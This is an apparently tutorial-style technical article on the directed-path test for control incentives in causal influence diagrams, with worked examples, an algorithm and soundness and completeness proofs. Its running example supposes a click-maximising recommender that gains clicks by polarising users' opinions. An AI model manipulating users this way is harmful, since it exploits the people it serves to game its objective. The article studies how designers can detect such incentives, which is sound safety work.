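# Graphical tests for control incentives in causal influence diagrams, and what their results show

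## The question the test answers and the ideas it needs

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and special nodes mark the decision an agent makes and the utility it maximises. Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1970s to help people choose well. More recently, AI safety researchers have used them to work out in advance what an optimising system would have reason to do. This work has produced a test for control incentives, which identifies the variables that an optimal agent could have reason to influence as a means to higher utility. The test needs only the graph, without any measure of how strong the effects are.

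The usual example is a content recommender. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) describes an algorithm that selects a series of posts for a user and is trained to maximise clicks. Its designers want it to match posts to the user's interests, but not to show polarising material that changes the user's opinions and so makes the clicks easier to predict. The objective does not mention opinions. But posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, so a system that is very good at getting clicks might get some of them by changing what its users think.

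The designers may have little idea how large these effects are, but they probably know which variables could affect which. They can tell from this causal structure alone whether the system could have an incentive to change opinions. An incentive to control a variable is possible exactly when a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing the same way) leads from the decision through that variable to a utility. Most of the difficulty is in defining "incentive" and "possible" precisely.

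The idea took several papers to settle. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind preprint, defined an "intervention incentive", which is present when an agent would gain from setting a variable directly, whether or not its decision can affect that variable. Ryan Carey and others followed with a second preprint in 2020. The 2021 paper, published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, combined material from the two preprints and defined the instrumental control incentive, which the directed-path test detects. A longer treatment forms a chapter of Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), and came out as a separate paper in 2025. It extends the definition from single variables to sets of them and adds a broader notion, the impact incentive, which also covers side effects.

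### Nodes, arrows and observations

The recommender's diagram in the 2021 paper has five nodes. The decision node is the posts to show, and the utility node is the clicks. The other three are structure nodes, which are variables that are neither decisions nor utilities. They are the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's influenced opinions, which the user holds after seeing the posts. The user's opinions have two nodes because the graph must be acyclic, meaning no chain of arrows can lead back to where it started. A variable that changes over time therefore needs a separate node for each stage.

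An arrow from one node to another means that the first may directly affect the second. There is an arrow from posts to influenced opinions, and another from influenced opinions to clicks. Posts also have an arrow straight to clicks, since a user may click on a post just because it looks interesting. Original opinions have an arrow to influenced opinions, because what users think after seeing the posts usually depends partly on what they thought before.

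Arrows into the decision, called information links, show what the agent can observe when it chooses. The recommender's only information link comes from its model of the user's original opinions. The original opinions themselves have no arrow into the decision, so the system can't observe them and has to rely on its model.

Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one. An arrow from posts to opinions allows for a direct effect of any size, including zero, whereas omitting it assumes there is no direct effect.

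In an ordinary influence diagram, only the part downstream of the decision has to be causal, and the other arrows may record only statistical dependence. A causal influence diagram requires every arrow to be causal, and the incentive test depends on this. The 2021 results also assume a single decision. This still covers supervised learning, where a system makes one prediction at a time, and contextual bandits, where it picks one action in each situation and receives a reward for it. It can also cover a longer process if the modeller treats the choice of a whole strategy as one decision.

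### From a diagram to a model

To calculate anything, a modeller has to fill in the diagram. Every node except the decision gets a structural function, a rule that computes the node's value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own noise term. The noise terms, or exogenous variables, represent everything the diagram leaves out. They are the model's only source of randomness, and the definition requires them to be independent of one another. The decision has no function until the agent supplies one. Everitt and colleagues call the result a structural causal influence model, a hybrid that the statistician Philip Dawid first proposed in 2002 under another name. Here "model" always means a diagram filled in this way.

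The 2021 paper illustrates it with a simplified recommender that has three nodes. The posts D are either political or apolitical, O is the user's opinion, and U is the number of clicks. The functions are O = f_O(D, E_O) and U = f_U(D, O, E_U), where E_O and E_U are noise terms. The paper doesn't specify f_O and f_U, so the example below uses invented ones.

Let E_O determine the user's type. Sixty per cent of users are persuadable, which means that political posts polarise them and apolitical posts leave them moderate. Thirty per cent stay moderate whatever they see, and ten per cent are already polarised and remain so. On average, polarised users click 10 times when shown political posts and 3 times when shown apolitical posts. Moderate users click an average of 4 times when shown political posts and 5 times when shown apolitical posts. E_U adds or removes one click with equal probability,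 so it does not change the averages.

The agent chooses a policy, a rule that takes the observations and returns a decision. A policy may also use a noise term E_D, which allows it to randomise. In the recommender with five nodes, a policy assigns posts to each possible estimate of the user's original opinions. In the cut-down version, the system observes nothing, so a policy is a choice between political and apolitical posts, or a random mixture of them.

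An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes. Political posts leave 70 per cent of users polarised and get 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 clicks on average. Apolitical posts leave 10 per cent polarised and get 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.8. Choosing between them by coin flip would average 6.5 clicks, so the only optimal policy is to show political posts every time.

### Interventions

To ask what the agent gains by influencing opinions, we need to distinguish changing a variable from observing it. Carey illustrates the difference with a sprinkler that is on half the time and a lawn that is usually healthy when the sprinkler is on. Seeing healthy grass raises the probability that the sprinkler is on to 90 per cent, but transplanting healthy grass into the garden leaves it at 50 per cent, because the transplant gives no information about the sprinkler.

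The second case is an intervention, written do(X = x). It replaces the structural function of X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. X then no longer depends on its causes, but the new value still affects everything downstream of X. A subscript marks the intervention, so O_d is the user's opinion under do(D = d).

In the invented model, do(O = moderate) makes every user moderate. If the posts remain political, average clicks fall from 8.2 to 4. The intervention do(D = apolitical) shows everyone apolitical posts, whatever the policy would have chosen. Opinions respond to these posts, so that 10 per cent of users are polarised and average clicks are 4.8.

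Neither of these isolates the designers' worry, which concerns only the clicks that the system earns by influencing users' opinions. The first sets opinions to a value that no choice of posts would produce, since some users are polarised regardless. The second changes both the posts users see and the opinions they come to hold.

### The nested counterfactual

The nested counterfactual U_{O_d} isolates the effect that the system's choice of posts has on clicks through users' opinions. To compute it, we first pick an alternative decision d, such as showing apolitical posts, and work out the opinion O_d that each user would have held under it. We then return to the posts the system actually chose, hold each user's opinion at O_d, and count the clicks. Formally, for any setting ε of the noise terms, U_{O_d}(ε) = U_o(ε), where o = O_d(ε). Both steps use the same ε, so the calculation follows the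 same user throughout.

With political posts as the actual decision and apolitical posts as d, the calculation for each kind of user is as follows.

| Kind of user | Share | Actual opinion O | Opinion O_d | Average clicks U | Average clicks U_{O_d} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | 60% | polarised | moderate | 10 | 4 |
| Always moderate | 30% | moderate | moderate | 4 | 4 |
| Always polarised | 10% | polarised | polarised | 10 | 10 |
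| All users | 100% | | | 8.2 | 4.6 |

The whole difference comes from the persuadable users. When the posts stay political but those users keep the moderate opinions that apolitical posts would have left them with, the average falls by 3.6 clicks, to 4.6. Apolitical posts would get slightly more, 4.8, because in U_{O_d} everybody still sees political posts, which moderate users like a little less.

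This quantity belongs to a different level of causal reasoning from the sprinkler example. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Carey distinguishes questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals, which may combine what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A causal graph with a probability table at each node, the sort of model the 2019 preprint used, can answer the first two kinds. Structural functions make it possible to answer the third. Nobody can observe one user reacting to both sets of posts, so estimating such a quantity from real data takes assumptions that no experiment can check. A fully specified model already includes those assumptions, so calculating the quantity within it is routine.

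### The formal definition

With U_{X_d} in hand, the definition takes one line. In a model with a single decision, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X in the decision context pa_D if, for every optimal policy π,

E_π[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E_π[U | pa_D].

The decision context pa_D is a particular set of values for the agent's observations, such as one particular estimate of a user's original opinions. In the cut-down recommender there are no observations and the context is empty. On the right is the utility that the optimal policy can expect in that context. On the left is the utility it can expect if it makes the same decision but X takes the value that another decision d would have given it. If the two differ, then some of what the policy achieves, or forgoes, depends on how its decision affects X. The invented recommender has 4.6 on the left and 8.2 on the right, so it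 has a control incentive on opinion. (The formula does not specify which d to use, a detail that matters once one examines particular models.)

The condition covers every optimal policy because a model may have more than one. If at least one of them does equally well after the swap, the agent can reach its maximum without relying on X, so there is no incentive under the definition.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe the same comparison less formally. They suppose that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and another that has all the remaining effects. X carries a control incentive if the first copy affects utility. In the recommender example, the first copy would be a feed that shapes users' opinions but that nobody can click on, and the second would be a feed that users can click on but that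 doesn't affect their opinions. The recommender has a control incentive on users' opinions if the choice of posts in the first feed affects the number of clicks.

A control incentive on X requires that the decision affects X and that X affects utility. In the group's example, Mr Jones is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would be glad to control the weather, which affects his grass, but the sprinkler has no effect on it. The weather would be the same whatever he decided, so replacing the real weather with the weather he would have had under another decision changes nothing, and there is no control incentive on the weather. A system may also change a variable a great deal and have no control incentive on it, because the change doesn't affect its utility.

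### What a diagram admits and what a model has

That second failure can happen in the recommender without any change to its diagram. If the three kinds of user stay the same but everyone clicks 8 times on political posts and 5 times on apolitical ones, whatever their opinions, political posts are still optimal and still leave 70 per cent of users polarised. But U_{O_d} and U both average 8, so there is no longer a control incentive on opinion. The diagram still has an arrow from opinion to clicks, although the function for clicks no longer depends on opinion.

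Two models can therefore share a diagram and differ on the incentive, which is why the vocabulary has to keep graphs and models apart. A model is compatible with a diagram when all its dependencies follow arrows that the diagram contains, even if some of those arrows go unused. A model has an incentive or lacks it. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one compatible model has it. The recommender's diagram admits a control incentive on opinion, and the first set of invented numbers is enough to establish that. (The 2019 preprint draws the same line but speaks of a graph being "compatible with" an incentive where the later papers use "admits".)

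A test on the graph can show only whether the graph admits a control incentive. Carey calls a rule that determines a property of a decision problem from its graph alone a graphical criterion. A graphical criterion for control incentives is sound if, whenever it returns "no" for a variable, no compatible model has a control incentive on that variable. It is complete if, whenever it returns "yes", at least one compatible model does.

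A rule that always returns "yes" is sound, because it never wrongly clears a variable, and a rule that always returns "no" is complete, because it never flags one, but neither rule is useful. When a test is both sound and complete, a "no" holds for every model that fits the diagram. A "yes" means that at least one such model has the incentive, so the graph alone cannot rule it out. This is a much weaker result, because that model may look nothing like the system the designers are building. Everitt and colleagues prove that the directed-path test is both sound and complete for diagrams with one decision.

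## Drawing the diagram and running the directed-path test

The directed-path test is sound and complete, so it never gives a wrong answer about the diagram. Whether the answer holds for a real system depends on how accurately the diagram represents that system. The search for paths takes a few lines of code. Most of the work, and nearly all the room for error, is in choosing the nodes and deciding which arrows to leave out.

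### Choosing the nodes

The modeller starts with the decision node. If the system makes one choice at a time, the node is that choice, which in the recommender is which posts to show. If the system acts repeatedly, the modeller has to reduce its behaviour to a single decision. Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe two ways to do this. The modeller can assume that every decision except one follows a fixed rule, or can treat the whole policy as one decision that sets the rule for every later choice. The first approach is poor if the other decisions would adapt. The second works only when there is a single agent, and it loses some detail because an incentive then belongs to the whole policy rather than a particular action.

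The same problem arises when another part of the system is learning. In actor-critic training, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor is trained to get good scores, and the critic is trained to predict the actual reward. Suppose a modeller draws the actor's action as the decision and the critic's score as the utility. The action affects the state of the world, but the state has no arrow to the score, so the test finds no incentive to control the state. Yet the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic keeps adjusting its scores to match the rewards that the state produces. The group advises using the single-decision test only when nothing else in the system would adapt to the change in question.

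The utility node represents what the training process rewards, which may differ from what the designers want. The recommender's designers want posts that match each user's interests, but they train the system on clicks, so the utility node is clicks. If they instead drew a utility node called "match with original interests", with arrows from the posts and the original opinions, the test would find no control incentive on influenced opinions, but that result would not apply to the system they trained on clicks.

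When an objective has several parts, such as clicks and subscription renewals, each part can have its own utility node, and the agent maximises their sum. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) shows how to construct such diagrams from a causal graph of the ordinary variables and a value function that splits into local terms, one for each variable. Each term depends on its variable and that variable's direct effects. Every term that is not always zero gets a value node, with arrows from all the variables in the term. A variable whose term is always zero gets no value node, but it can still matter through what it causes. The directed-path test flags such a variable if it is on a directed path from the decision to a value node.

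Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows, by definition. If clicks also affect something else, such as the system's next estimate of the user's opinions, the modeller can draw clicks as a structure node and add a utility node that copies its value.

The other nodes are the variables of concern and whatever connects them to the decision and the utility. The test can't assess a variable that has no node. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, describe a system upgrade that is meant to improve quality by fixing bugs. Their simple diagram has one path, from the upgrade through the bugs fixed to system quality. If the upgrade also introduces new bugs, the diagram needs a node for those and a second path through it. With system quality as the utility, the test flags the node for bugs fixed in both diagrams, but it can flag new bugs only in the larger one.

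### Deciding which arrows to leave out

The modeller draws an arrow wherever they can't rule out a direct effect, because leaving one out means assuming there is no such effect. Park and Lee (2026) state the same convention for causal diagrams in general in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, a paper on how agents can use causal knowledge to decide which actions to explore.

This makes wrongly leaving out an arrow worse than wrongly adding one. Adding an arrow to a diagram leaves every existing path in place, so the set of flagged variables may grow but can't shrink. If a modeller draws an arrow for an effect that doesn't exist, the worst result is a needless warning, which someone can dismiss after checking the effect. If the modeller leaves out an arrow for an effect that does exist, the test may clear a variable that the agent has an incentive to control. The mistake won't show in the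 output, and the designers have no reason to recheck a variable that the test has cleared.

The arrows that need the most care are those that leave the decision or one of its descendants (the nodes it can reach by following arrows forwards), because a directed path from the decision can use only these. In the recommender, they are the arrows from posts to influenced opinions, from posts to clicks, and from influenced opinions to clicks. The other three arrows run from original opinions to the system's model of them, from original opinions to influenced opinions, and from the model to the posts. Removing any of these three would not change any of the test's verdicts. The test does not depend on what the agent observes, because an arrow into the decision is never on a directed path out of it.

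Every diagram leaves out some variables, but it still needs arrows for the effects that pass through them. For example, posts might change a user's opinions by first changing the user's mood. If mood has no node, the diagram still needs an arrow from posts to opinions. Park and Lee state the general rule, called latent projection. If a directed path between two remaining variables runs only through omitted ones, the modeller draws an arrow from the start of the path to its end. Omitting variables this way never changes the test's result for the remaining variables, because each can still reach the same remaining nodes as before.

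A variable that affects two others in the diagram should keep its own node. Latent projection represents an omitted common cause by a two-headed arrow between its effects, but causal influence diagrams don't have two-headed arrows and require independent noise terms.

### The algorithm

Once the diagram is complete, the test consists of two searches and a comparison.

1. Start at the decision and follow the arrows forwards. Give a forward mark to every node reached, including the decision itself.
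2. Start at all the utility nodes and follow the arrows backwards. Give a backward mark to every node reached, including the utility nodes themselves.
3. Return the nodes that have both marks.

A forward mark on X means that there is a directed path from the decision to X, and a backward mark means that there is one from X to a utility. If X has both marks, the two paths join at X to form the path that the test requires. They can't share any other node, since that would create a cycle.

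Each search visits every node and follows every arrow at most once. With n nodes and m arrows, the running time is O(n + m), so it grows in proportion to the size of the diagram. Listing all the paths and checking which variables lie on them could take far longer. For example, a diagram made of 20 diamonds in a row, where the route splits in two at the start of each diamond and joins again at the end, has only 61 nodes and 80 arrows but more than a million directed paths from one end to the other.

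*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library that runs this test and several related ones. The user enters the diagram as a list of arrows and states which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. The library's page on PyPI, the Python package index, lists a tutorial on incentive analysis.

### Running the test on the recommender

The recommender's diagram has five nodes and six arrows. The forward search starts at the posts, follows one arrow to influenced opinions and another to clicks, and stops there. The backward search starts at clicks and reaches posts and influenced opinions directly. It then goes from influenced opinions to original opinions, and from posts to the system's model.

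| Node | Forward mark: the decision can affect it | Backward mark: it can affect a utility | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | no | yes | cleared |
| Model of original opinions | no | yes | cleared |
| Posts (decision) | yes | yes | flagged |
| Influenced opinions | yes | yes | flagged |
| Clicks (utility) | yes | yes | flagged |

Everything in this diagram can affect clicks, so the backward search doesn't rule out any node. Original opinions matter because they shape what the user thinks after seeing the posts, and the model matters because it determines which posts the system picks. A user with different original opinions might click more, but the system's choice of posts can't change those opinions or the model, because it comes after both. Influenced opinions come after the posts and before the clicks, so the test flags them, and this result worries the designers. The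 test also flags clicks, which is harmless because they built the system to get clicks.

In a second example too, every variable that the test rules out is ruled out by the forward search. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, consider a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects test performance directly and through attendance, which also depends on student illness and the number of graduate students in the class. The lecturer knows the number of graduate students and what reviewers said about a recent paper.

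The test flags attendance and test performance. It doesn't flag illness, the number of graduate students or the paper reviews, because the lecturer's decision doesn't affect them. This holds even though all three have paths to the utility, the first two through test performance and the reviews through the information link into the decision.

The test's result for illness depends on the judgement that the diagram needs no arrow from the decision to illness. If the lecturer thinks that students catch colds from each other in a crowded hall, the diagram does need that arrow, because putting the lecture online could reduce illness. The test then flags illness, even though the lecturer's goals and knowledge haven't changed. Someone who drew the diagram with only attendance in mind could easily have missed this effect.

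### The decision, the utility and paths of length zero

Sources differ on whether the decision itself belongs in the answer. Everitt and colleagues write that clicks and influenced opinions are the only nodes on a path from the decision to the utility in the recommender, but the library of Fox and colleagues also returns the decision, posts. The formal criterion supports the library's answer. It applies to every node in the diagram, and the 2021 paper allows directed paths of length zero, so a node has a path to itself. On a path from the decision to X to a utility, X may therefore be the decision or the utility, and the paper's completeness proof explicitly allows both cases.

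The definition from the previous section gives sensible answers in these cases. If X is the decision, the nested counterfactual replaces the decision with d and lets every effect follow. In the invented recommender, this means showing everyone apolitical posts, so average clicks fall from 8.2 to 4.8. If X is clicks, the calculation replaces the actual number of clicks with the number apolitical posts would have got, so the average is again 4.8. The designers learn little from either result, because both show only that the choice of posts affects clicks. The definition is informative for nodes between the decision and clicks, such as opinions, where it gave 4.6.

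Applying the test to the decision itself is still a useful check. If the test finds no control incentive there, then no directed path leads from the decision to any utility, so the test will find none at any other node either. The agent's choice then makes no difference to its objective, which in a diagram of a real system nearly always means that an arrow is missing.

With several utility nodes, X needs a directed path to only one of them. The backward search starts from all of them, so the procedure doesn't change. The test doesn't flag a utility node that the decision can't reach, such as income from a fixed subscription fee that users pay whatever they see. It flags the variables on directed paths from the decision to any of the others.

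The test doesn't show which way the agent would push a variable. Suppose the recommender's designers add a penalty for polarised opinions, as a second utility node with an arrow from influenced opinions. The agent may now have a reason to keep opinions moderate, but the test still flags influenced opinions, because the definition concerns only whether the decision's influence on X matters to utility. A designer who wanted the system to protect users from polarisation would expect this flag.

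### Two diagrams that fit the same data

Recording how the variables behave as the policy changes may not be enough to determine the arrows. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams of one situation, in which a variable X affects the utility U. One diagram has an arrow from X to U and the other does not, yet under every policy both give the same joint distribution, meaning the same probability for every combination of values.

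A three-node example shows how this can happen. Let the decision D be 0 or 1, let X copy D, and let U copy X. The true diagram is D → X → U. The alternative has the arrows D → X and D → U, with U copying D directly. If the agent chooses 1 with probability p, then in both models all three variables equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. In both models, the best choice is D = 1, with a utility of 1.

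The two models give different results for the control incentive on X. Suppose D stays at 1 but X takes the value it would have had under D = 0. In the true model, U copies X and falls to 0, so there is an incentive. In the alternative, U copies D and stays at 1, so there is none. The directed-path test gives the same results, flagging X in the true diagram but not in the alternative, where X has no outgoing arrows. Someone who adopted the alternative because it fitted all the data would miss the incentive. Telling the diagrams apart requires changing X while leaving D alone, which the agent never does.

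In this example, X copies the decision exactly. Adding some randomness would often expose the difference, but a modeller can't count on it. Suppose the true diagram is D → X → Y → U and each variable depends partly on noise. A different diagram reverses the arrow between X and Y, and has the arrows D → Y, D → X, Y → X and Y → U. With suitable probabilities, it matches the true model under every policy. But in this diagram there is no directed path from X to U, so the test rules out a control incentive on X.

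### A weaker sense of "causal"

Both three-node diagrams would count as causal in some work on influence diagrams. Shachter and Heckerman base their definition on responsiveness, an idea they developed in the 1990s. A variable is unresponsive to a decision if the choice makes no difference to its value. They call an influence diagram causal if it meets two conditions. A variable with no directed path from the decisions must be unresponsive to them. And if every directed path from the decisions to a variable passes through some set of other variables, the decisions must be unable to change that variable without also changing something in the set.

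The alternative diagram, with arrows from D to X and from D to U, meets both conditions. X and U both respond to the decision and descend from it. Each has an arrow directly from D, so no other variable lies between it and the decision. The conditions therefore don't restrict whether X affects U.

Shachter and Heckerman define causes relative to a given set of decisions. In their medical example, a doctor assigns a treatment, which affects whether the patient takes a drug. The drug and the patient's genotype both influence recovery. The diagram has an arrow from genotype to recovery, but genotype doesn't count as a cause of recovery, because no decision in the diagram can change it. Genotype can become a cause if the diagram also contains a decision about gene therapy, provided the therapy affects recovery only through genotype.

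This definition is reasonable for someone who only wants to choose well, because both three-node diagrams give the right expected utility for each choice. The incentive test also depends on what would happen if X changed and the decision stayed the same, and no choice in the diagram brings that about. Everitt and colleagues point out that the two notions coincide if every node gets an additional decision as a parent. In the alternative diagram, the missing arrow leaves no path to U from a new decision that sets X directly. Such a decision would change U in reality, so the diagram now fails the weaker definition as well.

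The appendix also includes a pair of diagrams that differ in the direction of an arrow between two variables upstream of the decision. Again the joint distributions agree under every policy. Here, choosing the wrong diagram affects two other tests, one for the value of control and one for response incentives, which are present when every optimal policy has to respond to changes in a variable. It doesn't affect the directed-path test for control incentives, which depends only on the arrows out of the decision and out of its descendants.

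### Merging and splitting nodes

Grouping the variables differently can change the test's result, even if the modeller gets every effect right. Suppose the recommender's designers draw one node for "the user's opinions" instead of separate nodes for original and influenced opinions. Opinions determine the system's model, the model determines the posts, and the posts affect opinions. These arrows form a cycle, which the definition of a causal influence diagram doesn't allow, so the designers have to delete one.

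If the designers delete the arrow from posts to opinions, the graph is acyclic again and looks natural. The system estimates what users think and shows them posts, and clicks depend on the posts and the users' opinions. But opinions no longer descend from the decision, so the test misses the incentive the designers set out to find. If they instead delete the arrow from opinions to the model, the test flags opinions. The result therefore depends on which arrow they delete. Splitting the variable by time, as the original diagram does, removes the cycle without deleting the arrow for any effect.

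Merging can also cause a needless warning. Suppose a node called "user's state" combines the user's mood and interest in a topic. Of these, the posts affect only mood, and only interest affects clicks. The merged diagram has arrows from posts to the user's state and from there to clicks, so the test flags the node. After the modeller splits it, mood has only a forward mark and interest has only a backward mark, so the test clears both. The first verdict was correct for the merged diagram because that diagram also fits models in which mood affects clicks. The split diagram rules those models out.

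Merging variables can only add warnings, as long as the merged diagram keeps every arrow and stays acyclic. Any path through one of the original variables becomes a path through the merged node, so the test flags the merged node if it would have flagged any of its parts. Merging may also lead the test to flag variables outside the merged node. For example, if interest affects clicks through the user's searches, then merging interest with mood leads the test to flag searches too, because a path now seems to run from posts through the user's state to searches and on to clicks.

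Splitting a process into more time steps can add warranted warnings. The original diagram covers a single round, in which the system's model of the user comes before the posts, so the test doesn't flag the model. A real recommender would go on to update its model. Suppose the system shows posts twice and uses the first round's clicks to revise its model before the second. The modeller can treat the whole policy as the decision, with arrows to both sets of posts. One path then runs from the policy through the first posts, the first clicks, the revised model and the second posts to the second round's clicks. The test still doesn't flag the initial model, but it flags the revised one. The system could have a reason to choose its first posts partly for what it would learn from the user's reaction. The one-round diagram couldn't have shown this possibility, whether or not designers should mind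 it.

### What the modeller has to know

The test requires the modeller to know the causal relationships. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which applies to causal models in general, but they think it is less severe for incentive design because many of the arrows follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. Some of the recommender's arrows do follow from its design, since the designers know that the objective counts clicks and that the system observes only its own model of the user's opinions. But the test's result for influenced opinions depends on whether posts change what people think and whether their opinions change what they click on, which are facts about users that can't be determined from the system's design.

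Data can help narrow the possibilities, but Park and Lee note that observational data generally don't identify a single causal diagram, only a class of diagrams that imply the same statistical independences. If the modeller is unsure whether an arrow exists, they can draw it. If they are unsure of its direction, drawing both arrows would create a cycle, so the cautious course is to run the test on each candidate diagram and clear a variable only if the test clears it in all of them. The test is fast enough that this takes little time unless there are a great many candidates.

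Everitt and colleagues also say that causal diagrams are poorly suited to representing causal relationships that change dynamically. An arrow is either present or absent, so if posts influence opinions only for people who are new to a subject, the modeller should still draw the arrow, and the test will then flag opinions for everybody. Changes of direction are harder to represent. Some users may adopt an opinion from a post, while others already hold the opinion and look for the post. An acyclic diagram can't have arrows both ways between the same two nodes, so the modeller has to either add time steps until each effect has its own place in the order, or draw separate diagrams for the two kinds of user and run the test on both.

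## Why the test is sound and complete

The directed-path test is sound and complete because a diagram with one decision D admits a control incentive on a node X exactly when some directed path runs from D through X to a utility node. Carey and colleagues proved this in their 2020 preprint (Theorem 7), and Everitt and colleagues proved it again in 2021 (Theorem 18).

The proof of soundness has to cover every compatible model at once, whereas the proof of completeness needs only one example.

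### Soundness

Soundness relies on the fact that, in a causal model, intervening on a variable can change only that variable and its descendants. The proof for an intervention do(D = d) fixes a setting ε of the noise terms and lists the nodes so that every parent comes before its children, which is always possible in an acyclic graph. It then goes down the list, comparing each node's value with and without the intervention. If a node is neither D nor a descendant of D, the same is true of its parents, since otherwise the node would descend from D. The parents come earlier in the list, so they have already been shown to have the same values in both cases. The node's function and noise term are also the same, so its value is the same.

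Now suppose that no directed path runs from D through X to a utility. Then either no directed path leads from D to X or no directed path leads from X to any utility, because if both paths existed, they would join at X to form a directed path from D through X to a utility.

If no path leads from D to X, then X_d(ε) = X(ε) for every decision d. The nested counterfactual U_{X_d}(ε) therefore holds X at the value it already had, which changes nothing downstream, so U_{X_d}(ε) = U(ε). For example, the recommender's model of the user's original opinions would have been the same whatever the system showed, so replacing it with its value under a different decision leaves the utility unchanged.

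If no path leads from X to any utility node, the same fact applied to an intervention on X gives U_x(ε) = U(ε) for every value x, including X_d(ε). Suppose the recommender's diagram had a node for the amount of data the user's phone downloads, with an arrow from posts and no arrows out. The choice of posts would affect the download, but setting the download to some other amount would not change clicks.

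In both cases U_{X_d}(ε) = U(ε) for every ε. The two quantities therefore have equal averages over the same noise settings in every decision context, so by definition there is no control incentive on X.

The definition concerns optimal policies, but the proof doesn't depend on the policy being optimal. When the test clears X, the equality also holds for a system that picks posts at random, one that is halfway through training, and one trained on some other objective. None of these systems gets any clicks through its influence on X.

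The equality also holds for each setting of the noise, not only on average. In the recommender, the system therefore cannot gain clicks from some users through a cleared variable while losing the same number from others. The argument never uses the probabilities of the noise settings, so it would still work if the noise terms were correlated, as they are when two variables share a cause that the modeller left out.

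### Completeness

For completeness, we need one compatible model with the incentive, for any diagram in which the test flags X. Both papers use the same one. Pick a directed path from D through X to a utility, and label its nodes Z₀, Z₁, …, Zₙ, so that Z₀ is D, Zₙ is the utility U, and X is one of the Zs. Give every variable in the diagram the possible values 0 and 1, and define the functions as follows:

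- Each node on the path after D copies the node before it, so Zᵢ = Zᵢ₋₁.
- Every other node except D always equals 0.

The noise terms have no effect, and the agent's choice passes unchanged along the path, so U = D. Any other utility nodes contribute nothing, so the best decision is D = 1, with a total utility of 1.

Suppose D stays at 1 but X is replaced by X₀, the value it would have had under decision 0. Since X copies the decision, X₀ = 0. Every node after X copies this value, so the utility is 0. Without the replacement, the utility is 1, so by definition the model has a control incentive on X. The same argument works when X is the decision or the utility itself.

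For example, the recommender can be drawn without the node for its model of the user, so that the system observes the user's original opinions directly. The diagram then has four nodes and five arrows: from original opinions to posts and to influenced opinions, from posts to influenced opinions and to clicks, and from influenced opinions to clicks. The proof that this diagram admits a control incentive on influenced opinions uses the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks.

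| Node | Parents in the diagram | Rule in the copying model | Value under the optimal policy | Value after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | none | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Posts (decision) | original opinions | the agent chooses | 1 | 1 |
| Influenced opinions | original opinions, posts | copies posts | 1 | 0 |
| Clicks (utility) | posts, influenced opinions | copies influenced opinions | 1 | 0 |

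The path has to go through the variable being tested. The direct arrow from posts to clicks is also a directed path from the decision to a utility, but in a copying model built on that path, clicks would not depend on opinions, so the agent would have no incentive to control opinions.

Both papers say that the only optimal policy in this model is to choose 1. Every observation in the copying model is always 0, because an observation can't lie on a path out of the decision. Only one context therefore arises, and every optimal policy chooses 1 in it. Optimal policies can differ only in contexts that never arise, such as original opinions equal to 1.

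The two papers word the definition slightly differently. Carey and colleagues require that, for each optimal policy, the two expectations differ for some context of positive probability and some alternative decision. Everitt and colleagues fix a context first and leave the alternative decision unspecified. The theorem holds under both definitions because the soundness proof covers every context and every alternative, and the copying model has only one possible context and one alternative to the optimal decision.

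### Why no other graph test can clear more

Because the test is complete, it can't be improved without information that the diagram leaves out. If another test used only the graph and ruled out a variable that the directed-path test flags, it would be wrong about the copying model for that variable, which is compatible with the diagram and has the incentive. The other test would therefore not be sound. This also means that any two sound and complete tests must agree on every diagram, which is why Carey and colleagues call the criterion unique.

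Either search alone would be a sound test, since the forward search clears only variables that the decision can't affect and the backward search clears only variables that can't affect utility. The theorem shows that adding a third check, such as one based on what the agent observes when it decides, could not soundly clear any other variables.

To rule out control incentives on more variables than the test does, a modeller has to know something about the functions, not just the graph. For example, if they know that posts change opinions only among users who never click on anything, then there is no control incentive on opinions, even though the arrows from posts to opinions and from opinions to clicks both belong in the diagram.

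### Arrows that the copying model ignores

In the four-node example, clicks do not depend on posts and influenced opinions do not depend on original opinions, although the diagram has arrows for both effects. Everitt and colleagues allow this because their definition of a compatible model does not require it to use every arrow in the diagram.

The longer treatment that followed the 2021 paper reverses the order of the definitions, starting from the functions and drawing an arrow into a non-decision node only from the variables that its function actually depends on. Arrows into the decision still come from whatever the agent observes. Under this definition, the copying model's own diagram loses two arrows and keeps only three: original opinions → posts → influenced opinions → clicks.

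The completeness proof in the longer treatment still uses the copying model and calls it compatible with the original diagram. That is correct under the 2021 meaning of "compatible". But if a model is compatible only with the exact diagram that its functions generate, the proof has a gap, because the copying model's functions generate a smaller diagram.

A small change to the four-node example fixes this. Original opinions now equal 1 with 1% probability. The other two nodes follow their copying rules 99% of the time, and the rest of the time each equals 1 if an odd number of its parents equal 1, and 0 otherwise. Both functions now depend on all their parents, so the model generates all five arrows.

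When original opinions are 0, choosing 1 makes influenced opinions 1, and clicks equal 1 with probability 0.99. Choosing 0 always gives 0 clicks, so every optimal policy chooses 1. If we replace influenced opinions with the value they would have had under decision 0, clicks equal 1 only when they follow the odd-number rule, so expected utility is 0.01. Because this differs from 0.99, the incentive remains under the definition.

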